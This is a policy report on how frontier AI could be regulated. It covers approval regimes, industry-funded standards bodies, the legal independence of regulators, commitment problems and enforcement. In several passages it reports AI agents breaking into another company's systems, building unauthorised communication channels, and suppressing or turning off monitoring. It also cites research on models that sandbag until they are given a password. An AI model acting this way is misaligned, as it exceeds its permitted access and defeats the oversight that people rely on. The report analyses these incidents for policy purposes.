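The developer first reports how much computing power it plans to use. If the figure is above the threshold, the developer applies for a training authorisation. Its application describes the model, the training data, the timetable, the planned release, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. The developer must also predict how well the model will perform at several points during training, with a margin of error for each prediction. The board checks whether the predictions are reasonable, then grants or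 refuses permission to train.

Those predictions are the most original part of the design. Suppose a developer predicts that its model will correctly answer between 50% and 60% of the questions on a biology test halfway through training. Training continues if the model scores 57%, but if it scores 80%, the developer has to revise its later predictions and perhaps tighten its security. The board can halt training in an extreme case, such as when the model matches the best existing ones after only a third of the run. The developer has a reason to predict honestly, because overestimating the model means paying for unnecessary safeguards and underestimating it risks a pause.

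This would let a regulator check some of the developer's private knowledge. But the unexpected capabilities problem that Anderljung and colleagues describe limits how well it can work. Salvador would allow wide margins for unusual models, and the wider the margins, the less the board learns from a correct prediction.

While the model trains, the regulator and the developer prepare for the final decision. The regulator leads work on the certification basis, a list of requirements the model must meet before release. The developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. Preparing during training saves time because a training run takes months.

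Aircraft rules are an example of how exact such a list can be. One FAA rule sets a minimum climb rate after take-off for two-engined aircraft, and another requires emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes. Unusual designs get extra requirements; the Airbus A380, the world's largest passenger aircraft, had 32. Similarly, if a test during training showed that an AI model would be able to browse the internet by itself, the regulator could add a requirement that the model respect the files on websites that list which pages automated visitors should avoid.

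Salvador wants each requirement to be specific enough to test, and the whole list to be comprehensive enough that meeting it would justify release. He admits these aims conflict. A list of precise tests may leave out something important while making everyone feel safe, so he leans, like Schuett and colleagues, towards starting with broader principles.

After training, the developer runs its planned experiments. It must try to draw out the model's worst behaviour with methods that future users could also use. The regulator watches some of the experiments and repeats a sample, preferably one it has kept secret in advance. It can also examine the model's weights and run its own tests. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for a more limited release.

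A model that passes receives a deployment card, which states where and how the company may use it. Any other use is illegal. The requirements vary with the planned use, and Salvador counts internal deployment as a use, so a company would need permission even to let its own engineers work with the model. A company with approval to offer the model through its own servers would also break the law if it published the weights instead.

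After release, the regulator retests the model with the developer as new techniques appear, inspects the company, and collects reports of accidents and near misses. Certificates don't expire, but the regulator can suspend or withdraw them, and it can fine the company. The developer has to give notice before retraining the model to fix a safety problem, but can usually keep it available in the meantime.

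Salvador's design gives the regulator the full range of powers, from inspecting the model to refusing training or release and stopping either once it has begun. Salvador pays much less attention to independence and considers the process equally workable whatever kind of body runs it. That may be true of the paperwork, but it is hardly true of the decisions, because an agency within the Department of Energy answers to a cabinet secretary. The outside experts on the board could resist pressure more easily than the officials, but the officials would also have votes.

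Salvador supports his choice of model with aviation's safety record, citing two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That figure leaves out the 346 people who died in 2018 and 2019 when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Salvador discusses how Boeing won an exemption from one requirement and hid what it knew about unsafe systems, but he treats this as a problem of enforcement. The FAA's certification of the 737 MAX is also evidence that a regulator with a full veto can approve something dangerous.

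### Five obstacles to approval

Salvador identifies five major challenges to his own proposal, and thinks that each needs a good deal more work.

The first is **unauthorised deployment**. A company could copy a model at the end of supervised training and let its engineers use it in secret, or win approval for one model and release another. Researchers have shown that a developer could train a model to imitate a weaker one until someone enters a password. Salvador hopes for technical checks on the hardware, and for protection and rewards for whistleblowers. Volkswagen, for example, fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, and admitted it shortly after an employee defied his supervisors and told regulators.

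The list of requirements may be an even bigger problem. Aviation regulators have learned from decades of accidents, but nobody has comparable experience with frontier models. A regulator may assume that the worst harm so far is about the worst that can happen. Even a list that covered every individual danger could omit accidents caused by a combination of two minor failures.

The regulator also needs reliable tests for whatever it puts on the list. Salvador notes that research on testing was growing quickly in 2024 but was still far from able to guarantee that a model was safe. This makes the previous problem worse, because a requirement that nobody can test is little use in certification.

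A computing threshold becomes outdated quickly. Salvador cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. It would therefore halve six times in four years, so performance that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about 1.6 × 10^24 in 2028. If computation per dollar also doubles every two years, the cost falls by a further factor of four, and a model that cost $150 million to train would then cost about $600,000. Salvador cites a forecast of a somewhat slower decline, to $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. A regulator that left its threshold unchanged would miss equally capable models trained with less computing power. If it lowered the threshold to catch them, it would eventually have to supervise anyone with a few powerful chips.

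The last difficulty is delay and cost, which Salvador worries could erode the United States' lead over China. To limit both, he would have the regulator plan early and review results as they arrive. He also points out that supervision helps protect that lead when it prevents a rival from stealing a model.

Salvador concludes that none of these problems looks insurmountable. He is probably too optimistic about the list and the tests, at least for a regulator that has to refuse models on clear grounds. But both problems would remain if the developer made the decision itself. A company that can't test for a danger doesn't know its model is safe either. Approval regulation, however, keeps the model off the market until somebody can make a convincing case for it.

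### A standards body paid for by industry

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis, proposes a body that would start with much weaker powers and gain stronger ones later. Hassabis published the proposal on 14 July 2026 (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He wants the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that stockbroking firms pay for and generally have to join. FINRA writes rules for these firms and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

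Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first voluntarily share their most capable models with the body for review up to 30 days before release, which would give it the power to see and to advise. Once its assessments had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market, which would give the body a veto. Hassabis says the system could become stricter if necessary, and might include coordinating a slowdown among the leading developers. That is a weaker power than ordering a slowdown, and he doesn't say who would decide that one was needed.

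The body would define frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. This avoids the outdated computing threshold that worries Salvador, because a model trained with little computing power would still count if it had dangerous abilities and the benchmarks measured them. But nobody can benchmark a model before it is trained, so this definition makes it difficult to require permission before training, and Hassabis doesn't propose to. The body would also review models before release rather than before internal use, so engineers might have been working with a model for months before the body could veto it.

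The proposal is incomplete on independence. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, but Hassabis doesn't say whether they would form a majority, or who would appoint and remove them. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need to hire excellent researchers and pay for large-scale tests. It would consult the companies on its first tests, and later write its own and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with tests that bear on national security.

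Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were among those who welcomed Hassabis' idea. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all favour outside testing before release and bodies that can limit access to models they consider too dangerous. The leaders of three major developers were therefore willing, at least in principle, to give up the final decision on some releases, but they had not agreed who should make it.

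### A board with 45 days

A bill in the US Senate, which opponents blocked in September 2026, would have created a public AI Safety Board with a legal right to access models 45 days before release. In Hassabis's voluntary stage, reviews last at most 30 days and reviewers have access only by invitation.

Access to a model for 45 days lets a board inspect it. If the company may not launch until the period ends, the review also delays the release, and the board could use that time to warn the public or the president about anything alarming it found. The board needs a separate power to refuse release if it is to keep the model off the market after the 45 days. A company that has announced its launch date may also treat the review as a formality unless someone can extend it.

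### Trusts and committees inside companies

Some developers have voluntarily given people outside their management a role in decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has considerable power on paper. In September 2024, the company said the committee could delay a release until its safety concerns were addressed. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made firmer commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The committee now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

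That is stronger than anything California's officials can do about a release under SB 53. The committee's weakness is its closeness to the developer. Its members are directors of the foundation, and most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when OpenAI made the commitments. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was an exception.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent but has less power over any particular model. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. But the shares don't let them veto a training run or a release. If they objected to one, they would have to replace enough directors to change the company's course, and the launch would probably happen first. A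 large enough majority of the other shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Neither body depends on the president, which may become more of an advantage as federal agencies lose their protection from presidential control. But each exists because a company agreed to it, and a competitor without such a committee can release whatever it likes.

### What the Supreme Court has ruled out

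For most of the past century, Congress made an agency independent by giving it several commissioners with fixed terms and forbidding the president to dismiss them without good reason. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) explains that Congress then created many other agencies, assuming they would have some independence from the White House.

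That assumption no longer holds for an agency like the FTC. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these, and told the commissioners that their continued service didn't fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, but on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

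Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, that officials who use this power act on the president's behalf, and that voters can hold the president responsible for them only if he can dismiss them. The FTC makes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases and sues in federal court. In the majority's view, all of this is executive power, so the removal protection was unconstitutional. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

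Slaughter had argued that Congress had long relied on the old rule and could reasonably require the president to have a good reason for dismissing certain officials. Roberts replied that this argument had no obvious limit, since it would also let Congress remove the Environmental Protection Agency or the Department of Commerce from the president's control. He added that freedom from the president often just makes an agency more subservient to Congress. The warning applies to an AI regulator, because one that the president can't control may still depend on the congressional committee that sets its budget.

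Before this decision, the Court had already struck down removal protection for the heads of two financial regulators, in 2020 and 2021, according to Ballotpedia. The new decision reaches much further. The National Law Review expects it to affect dozens of agencies, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* counted at least eight agencies whose members had gone to court over their removal.

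The ruling may also affect staff. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language about the president's power over his subordinates was exceptionally broad. It might extend to ordinary federal employees, though other precedents protect them. If it did, a president could put pressure on the engineers who test a model as well as on the commissioners who decide about it.

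The Court left open whether Congress may protect judges on specialised federal tribunals from removal, and it treated the Federal Reserve as a possible special case because of its links to the early national banks. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 on the same day, a Federal Reserve governor won her case against the president. Commentators disagree about how much that ruling settled. Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026) describes it as upholding the governors' removal protection. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* calls it a narrow ruling that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. Even if the ruling does uphold that protection, a new AI regulator would have trouble claiming the same exception because it would have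 no comparable history.

A federal body that licensed training runs, vetoed releases or issued stop orders would be enforcing the law against companies, much as the FTC does. Congress could still give it five members with seven-year terms, but the president could almost certainly dismiss them for refusing to approve or block a model.

A federal body that only studied models and gave advice would have a better chance of keeping its members' protection from removal, because the majority accepted that an agency with no executive power need not be under the president's control. But it is uncertain how much such a body could do, since investigating companies was one of the powers that the Court counted against the FTC. If the body could force developers to hand over models for testing, its members might lose that protection.

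Congress has other ways to protect a decision. It could specify in the statute what a developer must prove before release, so that a newly appointed regulator would still have to apply that standard. Courts could then overturn an approval unsupported by evidence, if someone had the right to sue. Congress could also fund the regulator through compulsory fees and require it to publish its reasons. These measures would not prevent a commissioner from being fired, but they would make a purely political decision harder to defend.

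Another option is to put the power outside the federal executive. *Slaughter* concerns the president's authority over federal officials, so a state could still protect its own AI commissioners from dismissal if the state constitution allowed it. A private body like the one Hassabis proposes would also be further from the president's control. But FINRA answers to the SEC, and the president can now presumably dismiss the SEC's commissioners. If Congress gave a similar AI body a veto and had a federal agency supervise it, the White House could still influence the body's decisions through that agency.

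## Commitment: keeping a promise to stop when stopping is costly

When a developer promises to stop if a model proves dangerous, it usually seems to have little to lose by stopping. By the time it has to keep the promise, it may have spent billions on the model, and a rival may be about to release a similar one. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan to announce in advance but no longer the best one to follow when the time comes. This can happen even if the promise was sincere and the people who made it are still in charge and want the same things as before.

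### Why good intentions are not enough

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that time inconsistency can lead to bad outcomes even when a government understands the economy perfectly and wants only what its citizens want. One of their examples is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but if people do, the best course is to protect them with dams and levees. A government promise never to build the dams would keep people away if they believed it, but they can see that once the houses exist, the government will prefer dams to flooded homes. So they build houses, and the government pays for the dams. A law against building houses on the plain avoids the expense.

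At every step, the government in this story picks what is best from then on, so it isn't short-sighted. It ignores only how people's expectations of its decision affected their earlier choices, because those choices have already been made. Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if each decision is the best one at the time, given what has already happened and that later decisions will be made the same way. They prove that a consistent policy is generally worse than the best possible one when people act on what they expect the government to do.

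In "Rules Rather than Discretion" (1977), Kydland and Prescott conclude that governments should follow rules instead of deciding case by case. They prefer simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from one, and they want changes to be slow and difficult except in emergencies. They suggest, for example, that Congress set rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after a two-year delay.

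Frontier AI may pose the same commitment problem as building on a flood plain. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running for years. If investors were sure that a government would halt a dangerous model whatever the cost, they might commit less money. Once they have committed the money, a halt costs more, so the government has a stronger reason not to order one.

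### The inflation example

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put numbers on the temptation. A central bank can raise employment for a while by creating more inflation than people expected. In each period it wants to keep the following cost as low as possible:

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of surprise inflation. The positive numbers a and b set the weight of each term.

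If a = 1 and b = 4, then once people have formed their expectations, the bank does best to raise inflation until the extra harm equals the extra benefit, at π = b/a = 4%. But people can work this out, so they expect 4%. The inflation then surprises no one and brings no benefit, leaving a net harm of 8. A rule holding inflation at zero would have kept the net harm at 0. The bank could do better still by persuading people to expect zero and then creating 4%, for a net harm of −8, or a net benefit of 8. People know the bank would be tempted to do this, so they don't believe a mere promise of zero inflation.

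Barro and Gordon then ask whether the fear of losing trust could replace a binding rule. In their example, a bank that cheats gains 8 now but loses 8 in the next period, when people expect 4% inflation again. At a discount rate of 10%, that loss is worth about 7.3 today, so the bank does better by cheating. The fear of losing trust can still make the bank keep a less ambitious promise, with inflation between zero and 4%. The promise can be stricter if the bank cares more about the future.

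An AI executive who believes that the next two years will decide who leads the industry has little reason to worry that breaking a promise to stop will damage trust in the company after that.

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposes appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, as an alternative to a fixed rule. In the example above, a banker who acts as if a were 4 would choose inflation of 1%. People would expect 1%, and the loss to society would fall from 8 to 0.5. The banker doesn't have to resist temptation, because she wants low inflation when the time comes.

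On these figures, the more the banker hates inflation the better, but the example leaves out emergencies. Rogoff adds economic shocks, to which a central bank could respond by tolerating some inflation to protect jobs. A banker who cares too much about inflation lets employment swing too widely when the shocks are large, so Rogoff finds that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. The equivalent for AI would be an outside body that takes catastrophic harm more seriously than the developer does, but would still approve a model if stopping it were costly enough.

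### What happened when countries tried it

Many countries have handed monetary policy to independent central banks, and inflation is easy to measure, so economists could study whether delegation works. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Those with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation. Political control made little difference to growth or unemployment, or to how much either varied. Independence therefore seemed to lower inflation without the harm to employment that Rogoff's theory suggests.

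But countries that dislike inflation may be more likely both to keep it low and to make their central banks independent. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that between 1950 and 1989 independence and inflation both depended on how effectively a country's financial sector opposed inflation. If he is right, a law granting independence may achieve little where no powerful group will defend the bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* also warns that such studies may have found only the immediate cause of low inflation, and notes doubts about how researchers score a bank's legal status.

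Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, add that countries often reform their central banks as part of a larger campaign against inflation. Argentina, for instance, pegged its currency to the dollar shortly before its reform, so what followed can't be attributed to independence alone. Zimbabwe gave its central bank more independence in 1995, which did little to restrain Robert Mugabe's government. Across countries, inflation fell after reform mainly where rulers' power was moderately limited. Countries with the strongest limits had usually had modest inflation already, and rulers facing the weakest limits could ignore the reform. Acemoglu and colleagues caution that these are correlations.

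They also found signs of what they call a seesaw effect. Where reform reduced inflation, government spending tended to rise, perhaps because politicians who could no longer use the central bank to please their supporters used the budget instead. Similarly, if a law let an outside body stop releases but not internal deployment, developers might make heavier use of the models they couldn't sell.

More recent evidence gives more support to independence. *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?* covers 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and finds that reforms strengthen monetary discipline, most of all in democracies. But larger reforms take ten years to have their full effect, which is a long time in AI development.

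Delegation probably helps if somebody is willing to defend the delegate. Rogoff's central banker is useful only if the government can't dismiss her for doing what it appointed her to do. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could almost certainly dismiss the members of a federal body that blocked a model. Those members would have to consider his reaction before ordering an expensive stop, so they would share some of his temptation to avoid one.

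### A promise to pause

Suppose a developer expects to suffer 3 units of harm if it goes ahead with a worrying model. Pausing would do it 2 units of harm if its rivals are behind and 5 if they are level, because they could then overtake it. In January its rivals are behind, so pausing would be less harmful than going ahead, and the developer sincerely promises to pause if a test goes badly. By June a rival has drawn level and a test goes badly. The developer now breaks its promise, because pausing would do it 5 units of harm, more than the 3 expected from going ahead.

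This may look like a simple change of circumstances, since the company could have promised to pause only while it was ahead. But the unconditional promise is worth more to it beforehand. Researchers who care about safety may join, and legislators may put off a stricter law. Say that this trust is worth 2 units, and that when the bad result arrives the rivals are equally likely to be behind or level. The developer's expected cost is then:

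- 2.5 if nobody trusts it and it pauses only when its rivals are behind (the average of 2 and 3).
- 1.5 if people trust it because it has to pause in either case (the average of 2 and 5, minus 2).
- 0.5 if people trust it and it breaks its promise when its rivals are level (2.5 minus 2).

The developer ranks the outcomes in the same order as in Barro and Gordon's example. It would most like people to trust it while it stays free to break its promise, but people who understand its position won't trust it. Its best realistic option is a law that binds it to its promise, so even a selfish company could have reason to ask for one.

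The public has a stronger reason. Suppose the model would do 20 units of harm, of which the developer bears only 3. Suppose also that each developer in the country would lose only 2 by pausing if the law stopped them all at once, since none could overtake the others.

| Position of rivals | Promise alone | Binding rule | Outside decider who counts all the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | Developer pauses at a cost of 2 | Same | Same |
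| Level, in the same country | Developer continues | All pause, at a cost of 2 each | All pause, at a cost of 2 each |
| Level, abroad | Developer continues | Developer pauses at a cost of 5, and the rival continues | Developer pauses if this prevents more than 5 units of harm, and the rival continues |

In the second row, the law changes the developer's decision and also reduces what the developer loses by pausing, because a company that stops no longer falls behind. A rule that applied to only one developer would lack this advantage.

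The rule and the outside decider differ when something unusual happens. Suppose the model is helping doctors contain an epidemic, and the public might lose 30 units if it is paused. A fixed rule would still require the pause, but a decider who weighed that loss against the 20 units of harm from letting the model run would not pause it. A decider who counted the harm double, at 40, would pause it and leave the public 10 units worse off. This is why Rogoff wanted the extra weight on harm to be finite.

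Neither a domestic rule nor a domestic decider can stop a rival abroad. How much this matters depends on the danger. If each company's model might cause its own accident, pausing one model still prevents 20 units of harm. But if the danger is that criminals will use whichever model is available, and the foreign one will be out within weeks, pausing might prevent only 4 units of harm while causing a loss of 5. A sensible decider would then let the developer continue, while a fixed rule would make it stop, for a net loss of 1.

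Stopping the foreign rival would take an agreement between governments and a way to check that both sides kept it. Hostile states have made such agreements before. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to open their missile sites to each other's inspectors.

### Promises and pauses in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

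The new terms closely resemble the developer's private calculation in the example, in which it pauses while its rivals are behind and carries on when they are level. The new policy is consistent in Kydland and Prescott's sense, because Anthropic now promises only what it can expect to want to do. Changing the policy openly was also more honest than keeping a pledge it no longer meant to honour. But the old pledge mattered most to the public when the race was close, and the new one doesn't cover that case. The change may still have been reasonable if Anthropic thought a rival would do the same damage anyway. No American law prevented the change. California's SB 53 would have required Anthropic to publish the change and a justification, but not to keep the pledge.

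OpenAI's conduct later that year is harder to fit to the theory. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for public release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. No law required either step, and OpenAI's competitors were close.

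One explanation is that the break-in raised the harm OpenAI expected to bear itself. After one public failure, a second could drive away customers and lead to much stricter laws. If that harm rises from 3 units to 6, pausing at a cost of 5 becomes worthwhile even in a close race. Shelving an update also costs less than shelving a main product, and OpenAI could keep offering GPT-6 Astra.

So these pauses don't refute the theory, but they do rule out a cruder version in which competing companies never stop. They are weaker evidence that companies will stop whenever they should. OpenAI acted after an embarrassing incident and decided for itself how long to pause. A company would have much less reason to pause over a danger that falls mostly on other people or has not yet produced an incident.

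The heads of these companies have asked for more than voluntary restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that the industry must improve its most capable models more slowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to do the same. They write that the larger difficulty is that each company can slow only its own pace.

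Competition is a separate problem from time inconsistency. A company that kept its promise to pause could still see a competitor release the same dangerous model. A law that applies to all developers in a country can deal with both problems there. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Amodei was pessimistic about coordination between countries. He thought that democracies' perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far they can slow down, and that the more ambitious kinds of global agreement were unlikely.

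### Rules that go out of date

Kydland and Prescott want rules to be hard to change, but AI is developing so quickly that such rules may soon be wrong. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while political institutions move far more slowly.

Legislation can be slow to take effect. The duties in New York's RAISE Act begin nineteen months after the legislature passed the first version. By the estimate Salvador uses for how fast computing needs fall, a model that took 10^26 operations to train at the first vote would take about 2 × 10^25 by the time the law applied, so a threshold of 10^26 would miss it. Correcting a mistake in a law can take much longer. Congress took 24 years to end the rule that let a drug go on sale if the FDA failed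 to answer in time.

An agency can usually change its own rules faster than a legislature can change a statute, but a federal agency normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them first. A body that decides about one model at a time avoids most of this delay. The Senate's proposed safety board would have had 45 days with each model, and Hassabis's standards body would have up to 30. Either could use a test devised after the law was written.

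Even 30 days may be slow during an incident. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI wiped a message board its agents had been using without permission, and that the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. Engineers had noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. A body with the power to order a stop could not have acted until someone recognised the problem.

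Stock exchanges automatically stop trading when prices move past a level set in advance, under calm conditions, so nobody has to make the decision in a panic. This works because everyone can see the price at once. There is no equivalent number for the risk from an AI model, so an automatic rule has to rely on a stand-in, such as computing power or a test score, which may stop tracking the risk as models change.

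However, a deciding body can adapt only in some ways. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2003) compares elected politicians, who want to win the next election, with appointed officials, who want to be known for doing their assigned task well. In its model, officials keep commitments better because the law gives them a fixed mission, which they pursue even when voters would like an exception. For the same reason, they serve the public badly if its aims change. Politicians follow the public's wishes, so they adapt better but abandon commitments more easily.

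An AI body whose mission is to prevent mass-casualty attacks could therefore update its tests every month, but it might keep guarding against those attacks after the public became more worried about something else, such as models escaping human control. A broader mission would let it respond to the new worry, but would also make it easier to find reasons not to stop a model when stopping was expensive.

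Lawmakers could ease this conflict by adapting Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay to apply only when a developer weakens its safety framework. A developer could tighten its framework at once, but a weaker version would take effect only after a delay, and never for a model already in training. Under SB 53, a company can lower its standard and release the model on the same day. With a delay of even six months, the company would have to decide to lower the standard before it knew which model would fail to meet it.

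## Enforceability: what happens when a developer does not comply

A developer is more likely to keep a burdensome promise if breaking it would be worse for the company than keeping it. A rule is enforceable only if someone outside the company can detect a breach, prove it and penalize the company for it. A speed limit, for example, does little if the road has no cameras, the cameras can't read number plates, or the fine is one dollar.

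Economists put these requirements into a single condition. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

d × q × F > G

Here d is the chance that someone detects the breach, q is the chance that the authorities can then prove it, F is the penalty and G is the company's gain from the breach. Suppose a company would save $200,000 by not writing a report. If half of such omissions are detected and the authorities can prove four out of five of those, the company has a 40% chance of paying the fine. Any fine above $500,000 then makes it cheaper, on average, to write the report.

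### What the fines are worth

California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As an additional sanction, Illinois bans developers from operating without a current disclosure statement. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

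These amounts differ greatly relative to a leading developer's revenue. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, which the company has not confirmed. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 7.5 minutes. A 3% fine would be $2.1 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. The actual European maximum would be lower for a fast-growing company like OpenAI, because the Commission has to use the previous year's turnover.

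In the invented example near the start of this report, releasing a model three months early was worth $1 billion to its developer. If that release broke SB 53, the maximum fine for one violation would be a thousandth of the gain, too small to deter the company even if the state were certain to win. The European fine is larger than the gain, but it deters the company only if the chance of paying is above 48%. With the 40% chance from the example of the missing report, the expected fine is $840 million, which is still less than the gain.

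SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million can make a company publish a report, but it can hardly make one hold back a product. Most of the law concerns reports, so the amount is more reasonable than it may seem. However, the same maximum applies when a company breaks a promise in its framework not to release a valuable model.

A company that a court finds in breach of the law may lose customers and government contracts as well as being fined, and injured people can use the finding in their own lawsuits. Many executives also obey laws simply because they are laws. But the lost business and the lawsuits follow only if somebody discovers the breach.

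### Finding out and proving it

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents involving its agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own). According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to his office during its investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these were cases the company itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

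The company may not know either. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. In August a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about earlier warning signs. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) quotes reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, and that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, which produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

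Other developers probably have similar blind spots. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain those models (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

A duty to report incidents doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. In August OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model getting past another organisation's security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This is a sensible correction, because failing to look would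 itself be a breach, and an inspector could check for it without waiting for an attack. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, as Fortune (2026) noted.

Employees are another source of information. The European Commission has set up an online tool for whistleblowers, and Bonta's office has publicly asked for tips. In his lawsuit, Bonta also accuses OpenAI of discouraging staff from speaking up about safety, which, if true, would make violations less likely to be detected.

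Once the authorities suspect a breach, they need evidence, and the company holds most of it. Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with published information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep engaging constructively with the attorney general. A court can order OpenAI to produce more, but that takes time. The state also needs people who can understand what it receives, and in late 2025 Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

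### When the authorities do nothing

Under procedural rules, a developer can release its model unless an enforcer intervenes, whereas approval regulation requires it to wait until the regulator approves the release.

An agency might have enough staff to examine only four of the ten models that a country's developers finish each year. Under procedural rules, the other six go on sale without close examination by anyone outside the companies. Under approval regulation, they wait. If one of the six is dangerous and five are useful, procedural rules expose the public to the dangerous model, while approval regulation deprives people of the useful ones.

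| Problem | Procedural rules | Approval regulation |
|---|---|---|
| The inquiry takes months | The public remains exposed while the company earns money | The company loses revenue and customers go without |
| The evidence is inconclusive | The enforcer loses and the model stays on sale | The company loses and a safe model may stay off the market |
| The agency lacks staff | Breaches go unnoticed | Applications pile up |

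The default also affects how willingly a company hands over information. While OpenAI and California disagreed about documents, OpenAI could keep selling its existing models. If it had needed the state's approval for its next model, withholding documents would have delayed the release. Partly for this reason, *Certified Safe* recommends that lawmakers consider an approval step in any regime for frontier AI.

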